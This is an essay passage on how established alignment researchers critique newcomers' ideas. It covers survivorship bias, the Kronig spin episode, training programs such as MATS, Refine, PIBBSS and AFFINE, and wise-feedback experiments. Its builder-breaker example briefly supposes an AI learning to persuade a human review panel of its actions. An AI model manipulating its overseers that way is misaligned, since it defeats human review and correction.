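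Bowkis and colleagues describe Wentworth's ignorant client in more detail, and their paper appeared after Wen and colleagues published their results. The critics' case therefore still holds, at least as an argument, after the first successes of automated alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues don't call the plan impossible. They think AI trained on easier tasks might also do well on hard ones, or researchers might divide hard judgments into parts that people can check, though both approaches have unsolved problems.

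Carlsmith is more optimistic. He agrees that conceptual research is hard to evaluate, because people often have no better way to judge it than by thinking about it. But he says a lot of alignment research is more like ordinary science, which people have a decent record of judging. AI could do a huge amount of this easier work first, including testing the methods people would later use to check conceptual work. The disagreement is partly about whether those tests would reveal the important errors in time.

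If only a superintelligence can test the critics' claim, then no earlier success can count against it, and a newcomer can never win the argument. Critics could address this weakness by saying in advance what would make them more hopeful. For example, they could plant subtle errors in AI-written alignment papers and predict what share the reviewers would miss. If reviewers caught nearly all of them, even in papers on difficult conceptual questions, the critics should become somewhat more hopeful.

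Critics also need to tell newcomers whether they mean that an idea won't work on a superintelligence or that it won't work at all. An idea that would fail on a superintelligence may still be useful for ten years before anyone builds one. Someone who hears only "this won't work" could reasonably drop a project that would have improved the systems people use. Hubinger's description of these ideas as whole research topics would have avoided that mistake, and it has turned out to be more accurate than "bad ideas."

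### Why lists of vindicated ideas mislead

Three or four famous cases can't show how often critics are wrong. People remember the dismissed ideas that succeeded, but nobody has counted the ones that led nowhere.

A list of dismissed proposals that were later revived makes critics seem wrong more often than they were, and it leaves out the good ideas that nobody revived. Suppose critics dismiss 1,000 proposals, of which 20 deserve more work, and other people later revive 4 of the 20. The critics were right about 98 percent of the proposals, but the list shows only 4 of their mistakes and omits the 16 good ideas that the field lost.

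Vague labels make lists of vindicated proposals longer. For example, some researchers now choose the text that a model first learns from with alignment in mind, which could be labeled "raise it on good examples." The stock reply to that proposal was aimed at people who wanted to raise an AI like a child, so this case doesn't belong on the list unless a critic is on record dismissing the idea of choosing the training text.

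Hibbard's case shows how easily a loose match can make someone seem prescient. "Reward the machine according to human reactions" describes both his column and the training of ChatGPT, but it also describes many schemes that would fail, including those that would lead a machine to produce smiley faces instead of happy people.

A fair count would start from a complete set of proposals made before anybody knew which would succeed. Wen and colleagues note that scientists usually publish their successes and leave out promising ideas that failed, whereas AI researchers record every failed attempt by default. Chen and colleagues' 30 human ideas are a small example of a complete set. For three of the seven faults, none of the human ideas both improved the scores and passed the check on general ability. So even experienced researchers working on well-defined problems in their own area often proposed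 ideas that failed on the first try. Most newcomers' ideas probably do worse, but that is a guess, since nobody has counted them.

### Ralph Kronig and the spinning electron

In physics, a senior critic famously talked a newcomer out of a good idea. In January 1925, Ralph Kronig, then 20, saw a letter by Wolfgang Pauli while visiting Tübingen. Pauli had found that physicists needed four numbers to describe an electron in an atom, but nobody knew what the fourth meant physically. Kronig suggested that the electron was spinning on its axis. He worked out some of the consequences that day and found that the idea explained a puzzling pattern in the light atoms give off.

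Pauli arrived the next day and told Kronig that the idea was clever but that nature wasn't like that. Kronig also got a cool reception from physicists in Copenhagen, and he didn't publish. That November, George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit, two young physicists in Leiden, published the same idea and got the credit.

Physicists had good reasons to doubt that electrons spin. If the electron were a tiny spinning ball, its surface would have to move faster than light. The idea also predicted an effect twice as large as physicists had measured. Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit heard about the first problem from Hendrik Lorentz, the most respected physicist in the Netherlands, and wanted to withdraw their paper. Their supervisor, Paul Ehrenfest, had already sent it off, and told them they were young enough to afford a stupidity.

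In early 1926 Llewellyn Thomas showed that the missing factor of two came from a mistake in how everyone had applied relativity, and Pauli soon accepted spin. Pauli's objection to the picture was partly right, since physicists still don't think of the electron as a little rotating ball, but he was wrong to treat it as a reason to drop the idea. A critic with the same doubts could have told Kronig to publish the calculation along with its two problems, and somebody like Thomas might have solved one of them sooner.

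The episode delayed physics by about ten months at most. Kronig lost the credit for one of the most important ideas of the decade, but he stayed in physics and became Pauli's assistant in 1928. The case is also a less clear example of harsh critique than people make it sound. Pauli's remark, as Kronig remembered it, was dismissive but almost friendly. Thomas heard a harsher version and wrote to Goudsmit that Pauli had ridiculed the idea so thoroughly that nobody else heard about it.

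The story of Pauli dismissing electron spin has the same bias as the lists of vindicated AI ideas. People tell it because electrons do have spin. If Pauli also talked ten other young physicists out of wrong ideas, he saved them months of work, but nobody would have a reason to retell those cases.

The loss was small because other people were working on the same puzzle and had the same clue. The three alignment ideas were safe for a similar reason. By Wentworth's own estimate, most newcomers from machine learning arrive with some version of the first one, so critics could discourage hundreds of people without making it disappear. Rejection does the most damage to an unusual idea that only one person has. If that person gives up, somebody else might not think of it for 20 years, and until then nobody would know it was missing from the list.

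## Feedback in mentorship and training programs

Training programs seem like a good place to criticise newcomers' ideas without driving the newcomers away. Participants usually have a stipend, colleagues and several more weeks to improve an idea after a bad reply, while someone on a forum can easily leave. Organisers have tried very different methods, from teaching participants to predict their mentor's objections to promising that nobody will judge their work. Their retrospectives describe no control groups, so most of the evidence is the opinion of organisers and of people who finished the program.

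### Wentworth's summer group

Wentworth's 2022 MATS program lasted three months, including three weeks of training. In *MATS Models*, he describes putting participants in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator," who helped the other two explain their ideas and then wrote them up.

In one exercise, a participant tried to turn a vague intuition into a mathematical claim while a partner kept asking for concrete examples. Wentworth told partners not to suggest solutions or failure modes, because it's easy to accidentally destroy a half-formed idea and replace it with a different one. He wanted them to ask for examples to the point of being annoying, and found that practically nobody was annoying enough. A partner helping the engineer develop the approval panel idea would ask who sits on the panel and what the AI would write about a particular software update,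 and would leave the objection about persuasion for later.

An engineer new to alignment would get critique in the Alignment Game Tree, an exercise in which about 15 people used one shared document to list alignment strategies, how each would fail, how to patch it, how the patch would fail, and so on. The engineer might start by proposing that a panel of people review the AI's descriptions of its actions. Somebody objects that the AI would learn to persuade the panel, so the engineer adds a check of the descriptions against the AI's logs. The logs turn out to be too complicated for people to read, so the engineer adds a second AI to read them, and then somebody asks who checks the second AI.

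Once the tree became unmanageable, participants looked for obstacles that appeared on many branches. One obstacle on the engineer's branch is that people keep having to judge something they don't understand. Wentworth hoped that newcomers would find such obstacles quickly instead of spending years on one patch after another. As evidence, he says that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant arrived by different routes at the same subproblem of finding human concepts inside an AI's picture of the world. By his account, Christiano got there within months of adopting builder-breaker, after years on other approaches. Their agreement is encouraging, but it could also come from shared assumptions.

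Wentworth found the exercise "delightfully chaotic," but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. He thought a dedicated group of critics or sticky notes on a wall might help.

In the most unusual exercise, participants learned to predict what their critics would say. John Wentworth called it "train a shoulder John," after the imaginary adviser on a person's shoulder. He usually said little about participants' ideas, to keep them from deferring to him, but for this exercise he gave them intensive feedback. They spent two days learning to predict him and a third day on Yudkowsky.

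Someone who thinks "John would say this fails" can still disagree with John, whereas someone who just thinks "this fails" may have forgotten whose opinion it was. Kulveit worried that people lose track of this difference. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* avoids the problem by having participants build and break a plan using only their own understanding, setting aside the thought that smart people have considered the question for longer. This keeps them from absorbing other people's prejudices, but also from learning about flaws they would never have noticed themselves.

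Wentworth's estimate that the program saved the median participant about three years was only an impression. When someone planning a shared house for AI safety researchers asked him for advice, he suggested an easier measure of progress, which was how often people changed projects, since they usually change after learning something. Most of his participants had changed several times. But a switch caused by lost confidence would also count as progress, and Wentworth warned that the measure would stop working if people aimed for it. He also said in *MATS Models* that he had no idea whether the exercises taught lasting skills, though participants said they got a lot out of doing each one once.

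He thought he would need more like a year to train researchers with skills like his own, partly because they would need practice on problems that nobody else has solved. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including finding a fast way to factor large numbers. For motivation, he suggested imagining someone you really dislike telling you, very condescendingly, that you'll never solve the problem. This may be the best use of contempt in alignment training, because the contempt is only imagined.

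### Refine and original ideas

Refine, the program Adam Shimi was setting up when he complained about the lack of feedback on the Alignment Forum, had the more ambitious aim of producing researchers with radically different agendas of their own. It didn't assign participants mentors, but Shimi and others gave feedback on their ideas. Shimi ran the program at the alignment company Conjecture, and in *What I Learned Running Refine* he scores the first cohort at zero out of five on that aim. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing work. One was still developing an agenda, one had moved into building up the field, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

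Refine had five participants, too few to show whether newcomers need mentors. Even if the program had given each of them a 20 percent chance of developing a radically new agenda, there would have been about a 33 percent chance that none of them succeeded.

Shimi mostly blamed recruitment and structure. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Although the program was devoted to original thinking, he also wished that participants had spent the early weeks looking for as many flaws as possible in models of alignment. He thought they came to understand the problem well, but more slowly than they could have, and until then mentors had to work hard to translate participants' ideas into something relevant.

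All five participants said they would highly recommend Refine. Several established researchers praised the participants' understanding of alignment, and others were critical. In a footnote, Shimi, the organiser, argues that the praise is especially strong evidence because of "the base negativity of the field." Praise from people who rarely give it is more informative, but as the organiser he may also have been more likely to hear it.

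Shimi decided not to run a second cohort. Doing it properly would have taken more work, MATS was already training many new researchers, and he thought his own research on why alignment is hard was more neglected. He had also begun to suspect that training people to find new directions was a way to leave the hard questions to others. When a commenter asked for statistics to compare the program with MATS, he didn't know of any.

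### PIBBSS and AFFINE

PIBBSS, a fellowship for people from other disciplines, came closer to finding the outsiders Shimi wanted. Its first program, in summer 2022, matched 20 fellows in fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and evolutionary biology with 14 alignment mentors for 12 weeks. The organisers judged that 6 to 10 fellows made interesting progress. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would have done otherwise.

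The PIBBSS organisers were most disappointed that fellows published too little. They suspected that academic habits led fellows to save their results for papers instead of writing forum posts, which delayed other researchers' chance to criticise and improve the ideas. Fellows with little research experience also struggled and would have benefited from more structure. This is a problem for the organisers' tentative plan to use fewer mentors because mentors are scarce, since the fellows who most need a mentor are probably the least able to rely on peers instead.

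AFFINE, a month-long seminar on alignment theory held in 2026, relied mainly on peers. It had some mentors, who gave talks and individual advice, but its 30 participants could also use an app to list topics they were willing to explain to each other. The organisers doubted that there were enough good mentors, and thought that having a mentor discouraged people from taking charge of the problem themselves.

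The organisers also told participants that nobody would judge their output, but participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. This fits Diehl and Stroebe's finding that people hold back ideas when they expect to be judged, and it suggests that an announcement isn't enough to remove the expectation. The organisers say it worked better to state the goal directly, which was ambitious theory that nobody could finish in a month. They believe participants eventually relaxed, and mention the number of whiteboards people filled, but admit they can't measure it.

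A month later, participants rated how strongly they would recommend AFFINE at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. AFFINE's retrospective says "the numbers don't matter". They are weak evidence, because people who have just spent a month in a castle-like setting with new friends would probably rate many kinds of teaching highly. For future seminars, the organisers want to begin with the hard problems and the ways existing models fail, add builder-breaker workshops, and give each participant a regular mentor. Like Shimi, they are moving towards earlier criticism, but they also want to leave more free time at whiteboards.

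### Feedback at MATS now

MATS has recruited many more mentors. It had about 20 mentors for 63 participants in winter 2023–24, and 57 for 98 by summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS lists 100 mentors and 120 fellows, though some projects have several mentors. Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with strategy and practical obstacles. Fellows submit a research plan halfway through the program and present their work at the end.

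Many fellows don't start with their own ideas. One large group of mentors begins with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows then have about a week to try some before stating their preferences. Another mentor assigns the direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow. Others let fellows pitch their own projects but usually offer some as well.

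Criticism is probably much easier to take when the project was the mentor's idea, as it may be for MATS fellows. MATS's results therefore provide little evidence about newcomers who arrive with their own solution, because the program often avoids discussing those solutions. AFFINE's organisers think programs that require results within months push newcomers towards easier and less important problems. Wentworth makes the same complaint about funding.

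Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues' *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* has the most detailed ratings of the feedback itself. Participants rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38 percent called it the most valuable part of the program. They rated their likelihood of recommending research management at 7.9. The median participant thought the research manager had saved them ten productive hours and was worth $1,000. On average, participants thought their research taste (their judgment about what to work on and when to stop) had improved by 1.35 points out of 10.

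These ratings are good, but they come from people whom mentors had selected from 429 applicants. Someone who was doing badly in week six might have given lower ratings or not filled in the form. MATS cautioned in its review of the previous summer that the effect of a participant's research and career is hard to judge until 3 to 12 months after the program.

### Do grades on research plans predict anything?

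In winter 2023–24, MATS alumni graded fellows' research plans, giving a median score of 76 out of 100. If the graders can recognise a good plan, fellows with higher grades should do better later. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website with 31 statistical analyses, tests this. The site lists no author or publisher, but its creators must have had access to the program's data, because it uses several years of MATS applications, mentor ratings and alumni records.

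One of its analyses, *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, compares plan grades with mentors' ratings and with later publications in three recent cohorts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Cohort | Fellows compared with mentor ratings | Correlation with mentor ratings | Correlation with number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
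| 7 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 86 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.23, means that grades account for only about 5 percent of the variation in how mentors ranked their fellows, and with 72 people it could be due to chance. The correlations with publications are so close to zero that they show no sign of a relationship, though the site calls them "generally positive."

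A low correlation between the grades reviewers give MATS fellows' research plans and the fellows' later performance could mean that experienced people can't tell from a newcomer's plan how the newcomer will do. Quick verdicts on first proposals would then deserve little trust. But useful feedback could also produce a low correlation. Suppose a reviewer gives a plan 50 out of 100 and explains its main flaw, and the fellow fixes the flaw and does excellent work. The grade would look like a bad prediction even though the criticism had worked. To tell these explanations apart, MATS would have to withhold the comments from some fellows.

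The mentors' ratings also distinguish poorly between the four qualities they cover, which include technical skill and knowledge of AI safety. According to *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow's work may give high marks for everything.

*Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, another part of the site, summarises a voluntary survey answered by 123 alumni. They said MATS had helped their careers mainly through the people they met and a stronger resume, and less through the skills they learned. If they are right, introductions may do more than mentors' feedback on their ideas to explain why a high share of MATS alumni still work in the field.

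### A difficult year at MIRI

Satisfaction surveys rarely describe what happens when supervision goes badly. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) gives a more detailed account, in a dialogue between Kwa, the LessWrong users Bird Concept and Raemon, and several of Kwa's colleagues. Kwa spent a year from September 2022 in a small MIRI group that Nate Soares loosely mentored. Soares talked with the group for about four hours a day, one week in every six.

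Kwa says Soares would state surprising opinions about alignment as though they were obvious, without really explaining them. When Soares found a flaw in one of the group's early proposals, he compared the proposal to training Kwa to predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, which wouldn't enable Kwa to beat grandmasters. He meant that an AI might not learn a property well even if its developers trained it to have that property. Kwa didn't find the comparison helpful.

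Kwa also says that when Soares thought somebody was confused or mistaken, he became "visibly distressed and sad," and that this taught the group to disagree with him less. Kwa was too afraid to raise many of his disagreements because he expected Soares to stop talking to him out of despair. He thought Soares could probably have talked him out of some of them. Kwa doesn't describe Soares insulting anybody, so this wasn't harsh critique in the usual sense, but it still discouraged disagreement, which is what opponents of harsh critique worry about.

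Other parts of his account support blunt feedback. Kwa once asked which research outside the group's main direction Soares would approve of, and they came up with two ideas, which Kwa worked on on and off for a few months. When he went back for advice, Soares explained that he had never been very excited about either and had only meant that they might not be totally useless. A plain "I wouldn't do this" would have saved Kwa a lot of time. Later, another researcher pointed out so many problems with the group's work that Kwa said he would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner.

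Kwa reports several of Soares's reasons for working as he did. Soares had warned the group that his time was limited, which he also discusses in his part of the dialogue, and said that short weekly meetings would be more of a burden to him than occasional long ones. He kept most of his detailed ideas to himself because they might also help people build more powerful AI, and he thought the group's chance of success was too low to justify that risk. Kwa was annoyed but didn't feel much resentment. He thought Soares had acted rationally given his beliefs, and said the group definitely couldn't have expected to do better without Soares, because the purpose of the project was to learn how he thought.

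Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, objected to the tone of Kwa's account. He said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He thought Soares had done a good job given his goals, although communication problems had slowed the project by a factor of about two. He particularly valued the last few months, when Soares looked at the group's research, pointed out where it was going wrong, and taught them how to notice similar mistakes. Vivek Hebbar was still excited about a direction that he said wouldn't have existed without Soares's mentoring.

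Peter Barnett's view was between Kwa's and Gillen's. He was disappointed with the results and found the conversations uncomfortable, but he felt like "much less of an idiot" about alignment than a year earlier. He thought things had improved around June, when the group finally understood what Soares wanted. That could partly explain why Kwa's and Gillen's views differed, since Kwa went part-time in March and Gillen arrived in May.

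Barnett also thought the group had repeatedly lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. He guessed that Soares had avoided giving directions either to see whether the group could find good ones on their own or because he thought telling people what to do goes badly. Wentworth gave his participants little feedback for a similar reason. Holding back in this way may be a good way to teach independence, but only if people know that silence doesn't mean approval.

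Kwa thought people learn a skill best on problems where they succeed at least half the time, and the group hadn't come near that. Wentworth, by contrast, wants newcomers to practise on problems they will probably fail to solve. Kwa planned to look for projects where he would find out sooner if he was wrong. MIRI lost him as a researcher because of a frustrating year of supervision, but he stayed in the field. According to METR's *Thomas Kwa*, he has since done interpretability research through MATS and joined METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

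### High standards and an assurance

Soares held the group to a very high standard and doubted that they would meet it. Psychologists have tested the effects of criticism that sets a high standard and expresses confidence that the recipient can meet it, which they call wise feedback.

In *The Mentor's Dilemma* (1999), Geoffrey Cohen, Claude Steele and Lee Ross had Black and White undergraduates write a letter praising a favourite teacher, then gave them critical comments on it. Among students who received only the criticism, Black students thought the reviewer was more biased than White students did, and were less motivated to work on the letter. These differences disappeared when the reviewer added that the comments reflected high standards and that the student could meet them. Adding general praise to the criticism was less effective, and so was mentioning high standards without saying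 that the student could meet them.

In the first experiment in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (2014), by David Yeager and colleagues, teachers wrote their usual critical comments on essays by 44 seventh-grade students. The researchers then attached one of two notes to each essay, without the teachers knowing which student got which. One note said the comments were there to provide feedback. The other said the teacher was giving them because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them."

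Students could choose whether to revise their essays. Among Black students, 17 percent of those who got the neutral note revised, compared with about 72 percent of those who got the wise note. Among White students, the share rose from 62 to 87 percent. Each figure comes from only about 11 students, so one student changes it by around 9 points. In a second experiment, a different group of students all had to revise, and the wise note led to better final drafts. This second result supports the first, but it came from the same team, and a program would want large independent replications before expecting effects of this size.

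These experiments come closer to builder-breaker than most research on criticism because they measured whether people produced another version. The comments were equally critical with either note. The experiments' main limit is that the researchers targeted one kind of mistrust, in which a Black student wonders whether a teacher's criticism reflects prejudice. An outsider who proposes an alignment idea may wonder whether the critic dismissed it because the outsider isn't important, but nobody has shown that the same sentence would reassure them.

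A researcher could write to the engineer, "You'd be training the system to persuade the panel. I hold these proposals to a very high standard, and I think you can write a version that deals with this." The second sentence is only worth adding if the researcher believes it, which is difficult with a stranger who has sent one paragraph. It's much easier at MATS, which made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, because a mentor there has already acted on that belief by choosing the fellow. The mentor only has to say that the fellow can fix the next problem, not that they will solve alignment.

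None of the programs reports using wise feedback deliberately, and several of their other practices have no close experimental equivalent.

| Practice | Closest experiment | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| Peers break each other's plans in Wentworth's group | Nemeth's debating groups and Curhan's cooperative groups | Fairly close, though those groups worked for only about 20 minutes |
| AFFINE promises not to judge output | Diehl and Stroebe's students without an audience | Loose, because AFFINE's participants didn't believe it at first |
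| MATS selects fellows carefully, and mentors then criticise them | Wise feedback | Partial, because admission isn't an assurance attached to a particular criticism |
| Participants learn to predict a critic | None | Untested |
| Research managers meet fellows weekly | None | Untested |

MATS could test wise feedback with hardly any extra work. Reviewers would comment on research plans as usual, and MATS would randomly add a wise note to half of the comments and a neutral one to the rest. If half of the fellows who got the neutral note revised their plans, a trial with 60 fellows in each group could reliably detect a rise to about 75 percent among those who got the wise note. Other reviewers could then grade the revised plans without knowing which note each fellow had received.
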